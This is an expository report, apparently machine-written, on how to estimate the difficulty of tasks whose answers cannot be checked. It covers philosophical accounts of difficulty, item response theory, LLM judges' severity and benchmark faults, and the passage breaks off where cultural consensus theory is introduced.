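# Measuring the difficulty of tasks whose answers cannot be graded

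## Difficulty, checking, and why a common scale is wanted

Task difficulty is how hard a piece of work is to do, whether it is an exam question, a research problem or a job for a lawyer. Examiners and AI developers usually measure it by giving the task to many people or models, marking the answers and counting the failures. This works only when someone can mark the answers. For much of the work people care about, nobody can do so yet, or the marking would cost more than anyone would pay.

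In this report, a task is checkable if someone can establish now, with an acceptable amount of time and money, whether a given answer is correct or good enough. It is uncheckable if nobody can do that now, whether or not a correct answer exists. An uncheckable task can become checkable through a bigger budget or a new method, or sometimes just by waiting.

The practical problem arises when a solver has a record on checkable tasks and someone wants to use it for a task that can't be checked. Suppose a language model has answered several thousand checkable questions, and its developer knows how often it was right. A company wants to use the same model for advice that nobody there can verify. If the model gets about 60% of hard checkable questions right, and the advice is about equally hard, the company might infer that the advice has about a 60% chance of being sound. People often reason this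 way about each other, for instance when they hire a graduate for her exam marks and then give her problems that have no marking scheme. The inference may be good, but it depends entirely on the tasks being equally hard, and it isn't obvious what would make a question with a known answer as hard as a question without one.

### Five reasons why nobody can check an answer

Four tasks will serve as examples. The first is a competition mathematics problem whose answer is a whole number. The organisers hold that number in an answer key, which is the record of correct answers, or the test that stands in for it, against which a grader marks each attempt. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. The second task is to say whether an unproved conjecture is true, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. That conjecture was still open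 in late 2025. The third is to write a legal memorandum advising a client whether a contract clause would survive in court. Only experienced lawyers can judge the memorandum. The fourth is to make a forecast for 2050, such as the probability that more than ten billion people will be alive then.

Only the competition problem can be fully checked. The other three cannot, for different reasons. Five such reasons are worth separating, because a correct answer exists in some of these cases but not in others.

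- Nobody knows the answer yet. This is the position with the conjecture. A correct answer exists all the same: on the ordinary view of arithmetic, either some even number breaks Goldbach's rule or none does. (Whether a proof exists is a further matter, since a true statement may have no proof from the accepted axioms.)
- Checking costs too much. An auditor could find out whether any of a company's ten million invoices is forged by tracing each one to its supplier. The correct answer exists, and so does a procedure for finding it, but no one will pay for the procedure.
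- The answer lies in the future. Philosophers dispute whether a statement about 2050 is already true or false. The dispute makes little practical difference here, because no one can use the answer before 2050 and anyone can look it up afterwards. A probability brings its own complication. If a forecaster said 70% and the population did pass ten billion, that single outcome is weak evidence about whether 70% was a good number.
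- The grader knows less than the solver. A client who reads the memorandum is in this position. A correct answer exists, and the lawyer may well have found it, but the client can't tell it from a confident mistake.
- There is no agreed standard of success. Judges who agree on every fact about two designs for a war memorial may still rank them differently. Here no correct answer exists until the judges settle on a standard, and a different standard would make a different design the winner.

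Several of these reasons often apply to the same task. The client knows less than the lawyer who wrote the memorandum. A panel of senior lawyers could grade it, but they would probably charge more than the memorandum cost. They might also agree that a missed precedent is a fault but disagree about whether the advice was too cautious. Most people who rely on such a memorandum therefore cannot check it, although a large firm that grades a sample of its own work can.

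Whether a task can be checked also depends on its exact wording. If the task is to supply a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, or an even number that violates it, mathematicians or a proof-checking program can check what a solver submits, even though nobody has yet solved the task. They couldn't check an answer that only said "true".

### Three notions of difficulty

Anyone who says the memorandum is as hard as the competition problem is comparing the two in some respect. Philosophers have proposed at least three such respects: how much effort a task takes, how likely a given solver is to succeed, and what the task requires of anyone who succeeds. Most of this work comes from ethics, where philosophers wanted to know why difficult accomplishments seem worth more and why difficulty seems to excuse failure, so their examples tend to be violinists and footballers.

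Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015), the most extensive treatment of difficulty, ties it to effort. Her short summary of the book, *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), contrasts most people tying their shoelaces with Jim, who has only one arm, tying his. It is an achievement for Jim because it is difficult for him. Hasko von Kriegstein's *Review of Gwen Bradford* (2016) explains how she turns effort into a measure. She counts only effort above a certain threshold of intensity, since otherwise a trivial exertion would outrank an hour of agony if someone kept it up for long enough. Complexity matters to her only insofar as it requires effort. A conversation in one's native language is complex but easy, while holding a heavy rock overhead for a couple of minutes is simple but difficult. Because the same task takes different people different amounts of effort, on her view a task is difficult only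 relative to a person.

The main defence of the alternative notion, low chance of success, is von Kriegstein's *On Being Difficult* (2019). He describes a terminally ill boy with one wish for each parent. The father is to fell a tree, cut it into firewood and build a bonfire, which he knows how to do but which will exhaust him. The mother is to hit two home runs in her weekend softball game, which will take no more effort than she would make anyway. Both parents let the boy down. We are inclined to excuse the mother because what she promised was difficult. We don't excuse the father in the same way, although his task would have taken far more effort. Von Kriegstein reserves "hard" for tasks that require intense effort. In his other sense, a task is difficult to the degree that an adult of average capabilities would be likely to fail at it. He wants both notions, and thinks the greatest achievements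 probably score high on each.

The third notion locates difficulty in the task's demands. Olympic diving, another of von Kriegstein's examples, illustrates this, and he uses it against the effort view. Officials rank dives by difficulty, and the ranking follows the skill a dive requires, with no simple relation to physical effort. He adds that most spectators could not perform most of the dives however hard they tried, and that some of those dives still seem further out of reach than others. This is also a problem for defining difficulty by chance of success, at least when the chance is that of a single person or group. A spectator's chance is about zero on all of these dives, so it cannot rank them. Similarly, unsolved research problems all have a success rate of zero but presumably differ greatly in difficulty.

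Two recent papers try to define demand exactly, and they do it differently. Dunkle (2025), in *Difficulty, effort, and ability*, equates the difficulty of an action with the lowest level of ability that suffices for it. The definition has several steps:

1. A person's level of ability is the share of relevant possible situations in which they succeed, out of those in which they intend to. A cyclist with a high level of climbing ability gets up the hill in many combinations of weather, gradient and fatigue.
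2. Order the situations by how many members of some class of agents succeed in them, from least to most demanding.
3. For a given task in a given situation, find the agents who succeed there and also succeed in most of the less demanding situations. The lowest ability level among them is the level that the task requires.

The condition about less demanding situations is there to exclude flukes. Without it, one lucky novice would make a task come out as easy.

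Hendrickx, in *Difficulty* (forthcoming in *Mind*), defines demand in terms of cognitive control, which is slow, sequential and deliberate mental processing, as opposed to the automatic kind by which one recognises a friend's face. Each person has a limited capacity for cognitive control. The difficulty of a task for a person is proportional to the share of this capacity they would have to allocate to succeed by the least demanding means open to them. If the task needs more than the whole capacity, it is impossible for that person. This account has the advantage of explaining why practice makes tasks easier. A child counts out 5 + 3 on her fingers, while an adult retrieves the sum from memory with almost no deliberate processing.

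So there are three notions, one of them in two versions. They usually move together, and it takes slightly odd cases to separate them.

Digging a long ditch takes a great deal of effort, but any healthy adult who keeps at it will finish. The task is therefore very difficult on the effort view and hardly difficult at all on the chance-of-success view. Von Kriegstein accepts the latter conclusion about a similar case, carrying one's own boxes and furniture downstairs, which in his terms is hard without being difficult. The two versions of demand also give different results for the ditch. Digging it requires little ability in Dunkle's sense, but for Hendrickx it takes self-control to continue through boredom and fatigue, and self-control draws on the same limited capacity as arithmetic.

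A task that nearly everyone can do is not necessarily easy, so the fact that nearly everyone can dig the ditch doesn't show that it is merely tiring. Hendrickx gives the example of a competent adult with pen and paper, who can reliably multiply both 12 by 13 and 1237 by 1923, though the second problem is plainly more difficult. The chance of success is close to its maximum for both problems, so it doesn't measure the difference between them, much as it failed to for the dives, where it was close to its minimum.

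Guessing a lottery number is the opposite of the ditch example, because it takes no effort and almost always fails. Bradford holds that people who call winning the lottery difficult just mean that it is improbable. Hendrickx likewise says that rolling a six by luck is unlikely but not difficult. The philosopher Alex Guerrero compares playing the lottery with trying to rig it by hacking. Both have poor odds, but on his view only the hacker faces a difficulty, because only the hacker's odds depend on skill. Von Kriegstein replies that the player also fails for lack of a skill, predicting the future, and that the rarity of this skill is no reason to ignore it. He is interested in achievement, which requires competence as well as difficulty, so he can call winning the lottery difficult without calling it an achievement, since the winner has shown no competence.

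For the purpose of measurement, Guerrero's argument seems stronger. Suppose one club player in a thousand can solve a chess problem, and a raffle has a thousand tickets. Club players then have the same success rate at both. A grandmaster would almost certainly solve the problem, but her chance of winning the raffle is still one in a thousand. Anyone who rated the two tasks equally difficult and used her chess record to predict her raffle result would be badly wrong. Equal success rates in one group don't guarantee equal rates for a stronger solver unless ability helps equally with both tasks. The forecast for 2050 is partly like the raffle, because careful analysis improves a forecaster's odds only up to a point, and no one's skill can reduce the uncertainty that remains.

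The remaining case is a puzzle that is easy for only one expert, such as a cipher in a script that a single living scholar can read. She solves it at a glance, while everyone else struggles for weeks and gets nowhere. Hendrickx's example is Kurt Gödel, who claimed that he could simply see the proof of his incompleteness theorems. If so, the proof was easy for him, and people who call it difficult have some other class of solvers in mind.

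Von Kriegstein draws a different conclusion from expertise, that difficulty should be measured against one reference class for everybody, tentatively adults of average capabilities. If difficulty were always relative to the person who acts, the violinist Jascha Heifetz, who could play the Paganini caprices without effort, would be doing nothing difficult, and Lionel Messi's goals would be no more difficult than those of an amateur who tries just as hard. Dunkle's default class is broader, consisting of everyone who has lived, is alive or will live.

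Neither average adults nor experts are much use as a reference group for comparing professional tasks. Average adults would fail at the competition problem, the memorandum and a proof of the conjecture, so all three would be rated as very hard. Experts would separate the tasks better, but the ratings would depend on which experts were chosen, since a problem that is easy for a mathematician may be impossible for a lawyer. Language models complicate the choice further, because a model that has read the scholar's publications may find the cipher as easy as she does and still fail at something most people find trivial. A claim that two tasks are equally hard therefore has to specify for whom, and a person who wants to extrapolate from a model's record needs the claim to be true for that model.

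### Attempts, standards and grades

Applying each notion may require one or more of three things: an attempt at the task, a standard for what counts as success, and a grade, which is a verdict on whether a particular answer meets that standard. Uncheckable tasks lack grades, but most have standards and nearly all allow attempts.

The effort someone spends on a task can be measured even when no one can check the answer. One can time a lawyer who drafts a memorandum, or ask her afterwards how hard she tried, without judging whether the memorandum is good. But the effort someone spends can differ greatly from the effort the task requires. Dunkle describes a man who searches his house for an hour for glasses that are on top of his head, and a woman who tries for hours to bend a spoon with her mind. Their effort is poor evidence about the tasks, because finding the glasses required almost none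 and no amount would have bent the spoon. Bradford's account concerns the effort that an activity *requires*, and one can't say what a task requires without a standard for success.

Asking people how much effort they felt is even less reliable. Hendrickx cites a patient with a brain lesion who felt no mental effort, yet performed no better on mental tasks than healthy people and showed the usual signs of finding the tasks difficult. Players absorbed in a video game tournament may also report no effort, including those who lose.

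Defining the chance of success on a task requires a standard for what counts as success, and estimating it requires grades. A mathematician's verdict on Goldbach's conjecture is either right or wrong, so some share of a group's verdicts is right, but nobody can compute that share. The problem is worse for the war memorial, because without a standard there is no share to compute.

Demand requires a standard but, in principle, no attempt or grade. Hendrickx points out that tasks you never undertook, or never thought of, can be more or less difficult for you. Dunkle similarly remarks that a man's failed attempt to assemble his furniture still had a level of difficulty. This makes demand attractive for uncheckable tasks, since one could hope to determine difficulty from the task alone, though the definitions don't quite support this. In Dunkle's version, the required level of ability depends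 on which agents would succeed, and someone who wants a number has to find that out.

Dunkle suggests that only possible actions have a difficulty. It sounds wrong to him to call drawing a square circle "difficult". A reviewer objected with a case of two groups of mathematicians, one trying to prove Goldbach's conjecture and the other trying to disprove it. One group is attempting the impossible. Dunkle answers that both groups take many steps that are possible and difficult, even though one group's ultimate goal is unattainable and so isn't properly difficult at all. This seems right, but it means that until somebody settles the conjecture, nobody knows which of the two goals has a difficulty level, let alone what the level is. We can still ask how hard the steps are, or how hard it is to make progress, which is probably what people mean when they compare open problems.

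For the four example tasks the position is as follows.

| Task | What would count as success | Who can grade an answer now |
|---|---|---|
| Competition problem | The number matches the answer key | Anyone who holds the key |
| Unproved conjecture | The verdict matches the mathematical facts | Nobody, unless a proof or counterexample comes with it |
| Legal memorandum | Sound advice, on which experts agree in part | Experts, at their usual rates |
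| Forecast for 2050 | A good score once the outcome is known | Nobody before 2050 |

### Two questions for any measure

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, put a version of the company's inference into symbols. Their purpose was different: they wanted to know when a benchmark, which is a set of test tasks that someone can grade, gives a misleading picture of the tasks that somebody cares about. They place every task at a point $z$ on a scale from 0 to 1, where larger values are harder, and write $s_\theta(z)$ for the expected success of model $\theta$ on tasks of difficulty $z$. If $\mu$ describes how the target tasks are spread along the scale, the model's expected score on them is

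$$S_\mu(\theta) = \int s_\theta(z)\, d\mu(z)$$

A model's expected success rate on the target tasks is the sum of its success rates at each level of difficulty, each weighted by the share of target tasks at that level. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy tasks right, 60% of medium ones and 20% of hard ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, it scores about 57%. If the target tasks are 10% easy, 30% medium and 60% hard, its expected success rate on them is 9 + 18 + 12 = 39%.

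The difference between 57% and 39% is why a bare average is a poor guide and why people want a scale of difficulty. Sun and colleagues prove a bound on the error this can cause when comparing two models. If $L$ is the fastest rate at which the models' performance gap changes along the scale, the gap on the benchmark differs from the gap on the target tasks by at most $L$ times the average distance the benchmark's tasks would have to move along the scale to match the target's spread. They estimated difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks, and 10 of them would need an average shift of at least a tenth of the whole scale to match an even spread.

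All of this assumes that both sets of tasks are already on one scale. That assumption is in doubt if the target tasks can't be checked, and whether it holds depends on the answers to two questions that apply to any proposed measure of difficulty.

The first is whether anyone can compute the measure for a task without graded answers to that task, though graded answers to other tasks are allowed. Sun and colleagues' own values of $z$ fail this test, because they come from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of solvers together from graded answers. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons*, treat dependence on graded answers as a basic property for classifying measures of difficulty. They note that an exam's pass rate isn't tied to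 any particular model but does require the solutions to the exam questions. They wanted a measure that would work even on problems that no person or model can currently solve, and a pass rate can't be computed for those because there are no solutions to grade against.

The second question is whether a given value means the same for checkable and uncheckable tasks. The formula assumes that it does by treating $s_\theta$ as a single curve, so the model should have the same chance of success on a checkable and an uncheckable task with the same value of $z$. The chess problem and the raffle violate this assumption even though anyone can grade both. With uncheckable tasks, the assumption can fail in other ways too. For example, a solver who can test candidate answers along the way may have an easier time than one who can't. And where there is no agreed standard, there is no chance of success for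 the curve to describe, so equal values could mean at most equal effort.

A measure can be available for every task without being comparable between tasks, and the reverse is also possible. Any attempt can be timed, but the solver of the competition problem stops on reaching the right number, while the lawyer writing the memorandum stops when she decides she has done enough. An hour on one therefore need not be equivalent to an hour on the other, which matters for time horizons, the measure that rates a model by how long its tasks take people. The share of correct verdicts on a conjecture would mean the same as the share of correct answers in a competition, but nobody can calculate it.

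## Solve rates and item response theory

The solve rate of a task is the share of a given group of people or models that succeed at it. If 30 of 100 contestants answer a competition problem correctly, its solve rate among them is 30%. Several American mathematics contests publish this figure for every problem, and *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used it to label contest problems by difficulty.

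A solve rate depends on the group attempting the task as much as on the task itself. Students qualify for the AIME, a math contest, by doing well in an earlier and easier one. A problem that half the AIME entrants solve is therefore much harder than one that half the entrants to the earlier contest solve.

The same is true of models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, scored 35,550 questions by how many of 30 language models failed them, giving more weight to failures by otherwise competent models. When they repeated the calculation with only the proprietary models, the new ranking of the questions had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the original. (A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.) The proprietary models were among the original 30, so two pools with no models in common would probably agree less.

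A solve rate also does little to predict how a solver from outside the group will do, as the chess problem and the raffle showed. Sun and colleagues point out that the capability of the models that fail a question matters, as well as their number.

### The Rasch model and the two-parameter model

Item response theory (IRT) replaces the group average with two kinds of number, an ability $\theta$ for each solver and a difficulty $b$ for each task. In the simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the probability $P$ that a solver succeeds at a task is

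$$P = \sigma(\theta - b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A solver whose ability $\theta$ equals the task's difficulty $b$ succeeds half the time. A solver with $\theta = 1$ succeeds 73% of the time at a task with $b = 0$, 50% at $b = 1$ and 27% at $b = 2$.

Researchers can't observe $\theta$ or $b$ directly, so they estimate them from a table with a row for each solver and a column for each task, where 1 marks a success and 0 a failure. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table. Because the fit takes into account who failed each task, it can correct for differences in ability between groups. Suppose half of a group of novices with $\theta = 0$ solve task A, and half of a group of experts with $\theta = 2$ solve task B. The solve rates are equal, but the difficulties are 0 and 2, and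 the model predicts that an expert would solve A 88% of the time while a novice would solve B 12% of the time. This works only if something connects the two groups, such as a few tasks that both attempted, because otherwise the table doesn't show that the experts are better.

The scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each difference $\theta - b$ unchanged, and so leaves every prediction unchanged. Researchers usually settle the matter by setting the average ability to zero. There is no natural unit either, which is easiest to see in the two-parameter model:

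$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

The extra number $a$ is the task's discrimination, meaning how sharply success at it depends on ability. Doubling every $\theta$ and $b$ and halving every $a$ changes no prediction, so the unit of difficulty is arbitrary. This is easy to miss in the Rasch model, which fixes $a$ at 1 for all tasks. A difficulty of 1.2 from one study therefore can't be compared with a difficulty of 1.2 from another without knowing what scale each study used.

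Differences in discrimination also mean that a solver can succeed at different rates on two tasks of the same difficulty. The table shows how often a solver with $\theta = 1$ succeeds.

| Discrimination | $b = 0$ | $b = 1$ | $b = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.5$ | 62% | 50% | 38% |
| $a = 1$ | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| $a = 2$ | 88% | 50% | 12% |

Two tasks with the same $b$ and different $a$ are equally hard only for a solver whose ability equals $b$. A stronger solver does better on the task with the higher discrimination, and a weaker solver does worse on it. The chess problem and the raffle with equal success rates among club players are an extreme case. The raffle's estimated discrimination would be close to zero, but only if people other than club players attempted both, since solvers within a narrow range of ability have similar success rates on the two. For this reason, Sun and colleagues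 chose 12 language models ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) when they estimated difficulties for most of their benchmarks.

A third refinement allows for guessing. Ding and colleagues fitted contest problems with

$$P = c + (1 - c)\,\sigma(\theta - b)$$

where $c$ is the chance of success by luck. With four answer options $c$ is about 0.25, and a solver with $\theta = b$ then succeeds 62.5% of the time. The form of the answer can thus raise the solve rate of a task without making the underlying problem any easier. The bare verdict on Goldbach's conjecture has only two options, so anyone can be right half the time by tossing a coin.

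A difficulty fitted to models' results describes what is hard for those models, which may not match what people find hard. Zhang and colleagues report that Rasch difficulties agreed only 50% of the time with a human consensus about which questions were harder, compared with 90% for the method they proposed. Ding and colleagues found closer agreement on arithmetic word problems than on science or common-sense questions, but many of their participants said they couldn't easily rank the science and common-sense questions.

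### The grader is part of the fitted difficulty

A 1 in the table means only that a grader marked the answer as a success, so any grading mistakes affect the estimates.

In the earlier example, a solver with $\theta = 1$ answers a task with $b = 0$ correctly 73% of the time. If the grader rejects 30% of correct answers, perhaps because the key lists "1/2" and some solvers write "0.5", and never accepts a wrong one, the observed success rate is 0.73 × 0.7, or 51%. For a solver with $\theta = 1$, that rate corresponds to $b \approx 0.95$, so the grader's errors make the task appear harder than it is.

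The size of the distortion depends on the solver's ability. A solver with $\theta = 3$ answers correctly 95% of the time but gets credit only 67% of the time, which implies $b \approx 2.3$. For a solver with $\theta = -1$, the same calculation gives $b \approx 0.46$. No single difficulty fits all three solvers, because even a perfect solver can't score above 70%. A two-parameter fit would probably account for part of this by lowering the discrimination, so the strict grader would make the task look both harder and less dependent on ability.

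A lenient grader makes the task look easier. If the grader accepts every correct answer and also 30% of wrong ones, the observed solve rate rises to 81% and the task appears to have $b \approx -0.46$. Leniency is probably the more common error when the grader knows less than the solver, as when a client grades a legal memorandum.

Widely used benchmarks contain faulty tasks. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) fitted a Rasch model to the results of AI agents, which are language models together with the software they act through. They warn that a task's fitted difficulty may include its feasibility, the strictness of its grading, how familiar it is to the agents, and noise. One of their tasks comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems graded by automatic tests. Agents solved it 9% of the time, and its fitted difficulty of 2.58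 put it in the hardest tenth of that benchmark. But an OpenAI audit had flagged the task because its description left out information that a solver needs. The audit covered 138 tasks that models often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Many of the tasks with the highest fitted difficulty may rank there because of such faults.

### From fitted difficulty to human time

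Since $b$ has no unit, it would be useful to convert it into something people already understand. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, convert it into minutes of human work. They pooled successes and failures from five benchmarks and fitted one two-parameter model to the whole table, of which 51% was full. One of the five was a set of 170 computing tasks from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR had also recorded how long each task takes a person with relevant expertise. Liu and colleagues used these times to fit a straight line,

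$$\log h = \text{slope} \times b + \text{intercept}$$

where $h$ is human completion time. They then used the line to predict human times for tasks in the other four benchmarks from their fitted difficulties alone.

The line accounts for 81% of the variation in log time across METR's tasks ($R^2 = 0.81$). Each extra unit of $b$ goes with 2.26 times as much human time, so a task two units harder than a ten-minute task would take about 51 minutes. Liu and colleagues had reason to expect a straight line. If models' ability on the IRT scale rises linearly over the years, while the length of the tasks they can do grows exponentially, as METR had found, then ability rises linearly with the logarithm of task length. This argument is sound only if both trends hold, so most of the evidence for a straight line has to come from the fit itself.

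They checked the predictions against human times on two benchmarks. One was SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks annotators had sorted into four bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. The median prediction rose from each band to the next, and the predictions matched the bands better than predictions from plain solve rates or estimates that two language models made from the task descriptions.

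The other check used Cybench, a collection of computer-security competition challenges, each listed with the time until someone first solved it. The correlation was weaker ($R^2 = 0.45$), but 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the recorded time. Most of the tasks compared were probably of fairly similar length, since otherwise predictions that close would have produced a stronger correlation. Liu and colleagues also left out every Cybench task that no model solved, because its difficulty estimate would be unreliable, so the check does not cover the hardest tasks.

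MLE-bench, another benchmark used by Liu and colleagues, shows how much $b$ depends on the standard of success. It consists of machine-learning competitions, and they entered each one in the table three times, with success defined as any valid submission, a score above the median, or a medal. The predicted human time was mostly between 4 and 64 hours for a medal, and often far less for a valid submission.

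The remaining benchmark, GDPval, is the closest of the five to uncheckable work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and have open-ended answers, so no program can mark them against a key. Liu and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, mark each answer from 1 to 5 and counted 4 or more as a success. The instructions described a 4 as "close to meeting the requirements". The judge had no expert answers to compare against, and Liu and colleagues concede that its marks are at best a proxy for experts' preferences. One of the models it marked was a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro.

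The predicted human time for GDPval tasks was most often between about 4 and 15 minutes. That seems short for tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years of experience designed to reflect their real work. A lenient judge would produce this result, because it would lower every $b$, and the line would convert lower values into shorter times. The GDPval tasks are also placed on the scale only indirectly. According to the study's list of models, no model attempted both METR's tasks and GDPval's. The two sets are therefore linked only through other tasks, mostly from SWE-bench, that some models attempted along with METR's and others along with GDPval's.

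GDPval's discrimination was also much lower than that of METR's tasks, 1.10 against 3.92. A model whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty would succeed 98% of the time with METR's discrimination and 75% of the time with GDPval's. So even if the difficulty estimates were right, a METR task and a GDPval task with the same $b$ would not give most models the same chance of success. Liu and colleagues' data don't show how much of the difference is due to the tasks and how much to the judge.

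Krsteski and Meyer tested the same relation on a wider mix of work and found it much weaker. Their 17 benchmarks covered office tasks, web navigation and competition mathematics as well as software. For the 1,676 tasks with human times, the rank correlation between those times and the predictions from fitted difficulty was 0.42. When they fitted the relation on all but one benchmark and tested it on the one left out, the correlation averaged 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.28 across benchmarks.

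The two studies report different statistics, but this explains only a little of the gap between them. An $R^2$ of 0.81 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.9, which is still about twice the other study's correlation. Overfitting in Liu and colleagues' line is also unlikely to explain the gap. A rising straight line in one variable leaves the tasks in the same order as their difficulties, so testing on new tasks should hardly change a rank correlation.

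The spread of task lengths probably matters more. METR's tasks run from single steps on a computer to research engineering, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty would separate the two. Among tasks of similar length, the same amount of scatter produces a much lower correlation. This would also explain why the relation was weaker on Cybench.

The human times may be another cause. METR meant its times to show how long a relevant expert new to the particular task would take. A first-solve time in a competition is the fastest solver's time, and the SWE-bench bands are coarse estimates. A corpus that combines sources like these probably contains several different quantities labelled "human time", although Krsteski and Meyer do not test this.

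The 17 benchmarks also have different graders, and a stricter grader raises $b$ without making people any slower. I doubt that this accounts for much of the gap. If the main problem were differences in strictness between benchmarks, the correlation should be clearly higher within a single benchmark, where strictness is the same for every task, but 0.46 is hardly higher than 0.42. Errors that differ from task to task would still matter. In its audit, OpenAI discussed another SWE-bench task as a case of contamination, which means that a model has probably seen the problem or its solution in training. Agents solved it 72% of the time and its fitted difficulty was −2.35, but a person who had never seen the problem would not have that advantage.

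I think fitted difficulty distinguishes tasks that take minutes from tasks that take days quite well, but it is a poor guide to whether a task takes one hour or three. The conversion to human time starts from graded answers, so it still requires a grader.

### Tasks that nobody solves and tasks that nobody can mark

Suppose ten solvers with $\theta = 1$ attempt a task and all fail. If the task had difficulty $b = 1$, the probability of ten failures would be about 0.1%. At $b = 3$ it is 28%, at $b = 5$ it is 83%, and at $b = 10$ it is 99.9%. The probability keeps rising as $b$ grows, so the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. The failures rule out low difficulties but barely distinguish between high ones.

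Many researchers, including Krsteski and Meyer, add a prior, an assumption made in advance about how difficulties are distributed. This gives unsolved tasks a finite difficulty, but the prior largely determines how high it is. Zhang and colleagues set aside the questions that every model or no model solved, about 2% of the total, and assigned them the lowest and highest difficulty, respectively, by convention. All unsolved tasks then tie as the most difficult, as they do when ranked by solve rate.

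An uncheckable task has an empty column in the table, however many solvers have attempted it, because nobody can grade their attempts as 1 or 0. An unsolved task, by contrast, has a column of zeros.

IRT handles missing results well. When Liu and colleagues deleted 70% of their recorded results, leaving about 15% of the table filled, the new difficulty estimates still had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the old ones. But they deleted results at random, so most tasks would have kept some. For a task with no results, a fit with a prior centred on zero would return zero, the assumed average, however hard the task was. A better estimate requires grades, obtained either by treating the answer key as another unknown to estimate or by asking judges to mark the answers.

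### Judges in place of an answer key

Judges differ in how strict they are. The many-facet Rasch model deals with this by giving each judge a severity, $\rho$. For marks on a scale such as 1 to 5,

$$\log \frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)} = \theta - b - \rho - \tau_c$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds that an answer gets mark $c + 1$ rather than $c$. On the right, $\theta$ is the solver's ability and $b$ the task's difficulty, as before, and $\tau_c$ is how hard it is to move up from mark $c$ to the next. If the only marks are pass and fail, and $\tau$ is zero, the probability of passing is $P = \sigma(\theta - b - \rho)$. A solver with $\theta = 1$ then passes a task with $b = 0$ 73% of the time if the judge's severity $\rho$ is 0, and 50% of the time if it is 1.

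A solver would also pass a task with $b = 1$ half the time if the milder judge graded it. Difficulty and severity enter the formula in the same way, so we can separate them only if different judges grade some of the same tasks. *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* describes the mistake of having one judge mark every answer to one question and another judge mark every answer to the next. If the second question gets lower marks, we can't tell whether the question was harder or the judge was harsher. The remedy is to rotate the judges so that several mark each question.

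For language-model judges, the correction can be large. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 of them mark 977 Brazilian practice essays out of 1,000 points. The harshest and the most lenient were 219 points apart on average, although all 12 had correlations with the human marks between 0.47 and 0.56. A developer who chose a judge by that correlation would not notice the difference in severity. Severity can also change when a company updates a model. One version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet marked the same essays 133 points lower than the version before it. If a developer switched to the newer version between two batches of tasks without correcting for this, the second batch would look harder.

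The many-facet model can't remove an error that all the judges share. If every judge's severity goes up by 1 and every task's difficulty goes down by 1, the predicted marks stay the same, so we can't tell from the marks which description is right. Analysts therefore have to choose a zero for the severity scale, and they often use the average judge. Any harshness or leniency shared by the whole panel then becomes part of the tasks' estimated difficulty.

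Sunkavalli's English essays provide an example of shared harshness. They came in four sets, each with marks from two trained human raters. All 11 language models that marked them were harsher than the humans on every set, by between 12% and 31% of the scoring range on average, while the two humans differed from each other by about 1%. The shared harshness was visible only because the human marks were there for comparison. Without them the panel would have looked like a mixture of strict and lenient judges, and the essays would have looked worse than the humans thought they were. (The humans might share an error of their own, which would take yet another standard to detect.)

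Human marks on a sample of answers can correct part of such an error. On the Brazilian essays, using 100 human-marked essays to correct each judge's average severity reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. The remaining error was mostly disagreement about particular essays, which a single severity value per judge can't represent. Averaging repeated marks from the same judge on each essay made the marks more stable but not much more accurate. For a task whose answers can't be checked, it is often unclear where trustworthy marks for a sample would come from.

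The choice of raters can affect the estimates even after the model adjusts for each rater's severity. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted many-facet models separately to ratings of the same 1,600 news summaries by eight humans and by 17 small language models. The two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of only 0.37. The three expert humans and the seven largest language models agreed more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.69, so some of the disagreement was due to weaker raters.

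The disagreements also varied with the quality being judged. The language models' marks departed most from the fitted model's predictions on whether a summary was consistent with its source, and the humans' marks on whether it was coherent. A panel of language models could therefore make tasks that depend on factual accuracy look harder or easier, relative to other tasks, than a panel of humans would. Estimating a severity for each judge wouldn't correct this.

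Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* states that the model treats each judge as an independent expert. Independence is least plausible when the answer is unknown, because judges who can't check an answer tend to rely on the same expectations. Suppose a panel of mathematicians graded answers of just "true" or "false" to Goldbach's conjecture. Most mathematicians expect it to be true, so nearly all the judges would pass "true" and fail "false". The judges would agree, the model would fit well, and the task's estimated difficulty would be low because most solvers would also answer "true". That estimate would measure how hard it is to give the expected answer, and it would be the same if the conjecture were false.

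## Estimating difficulty when the answer key is unknown

The alternative to asking judges for grades is to estimate the answer key along with the other unknowns. Anthropologists developed the main method because they often interview people who know a subject that they themselves don't. The anthropologist Boster, for example, led Aguaruna informants in the Amazon through their gardens and asked them to name the variety of each manioc plant. When he asked again, the informants who agreed most with each other also agreed most with their own earlier answers. Boster concluded that agreement among informants was a sign of knowledge.

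*Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) turned this idea into a statistical model, the start of what is now called cultural consensus theory. In its example, tennis players questioned about the game should agree with each other more than non-players do, because the players know the same facts while the non-players are guessing.

### Competence from agreement

Batchelder and Romney (1988), in *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, set out the mathematics for true/false questions. Their model has three axioms:

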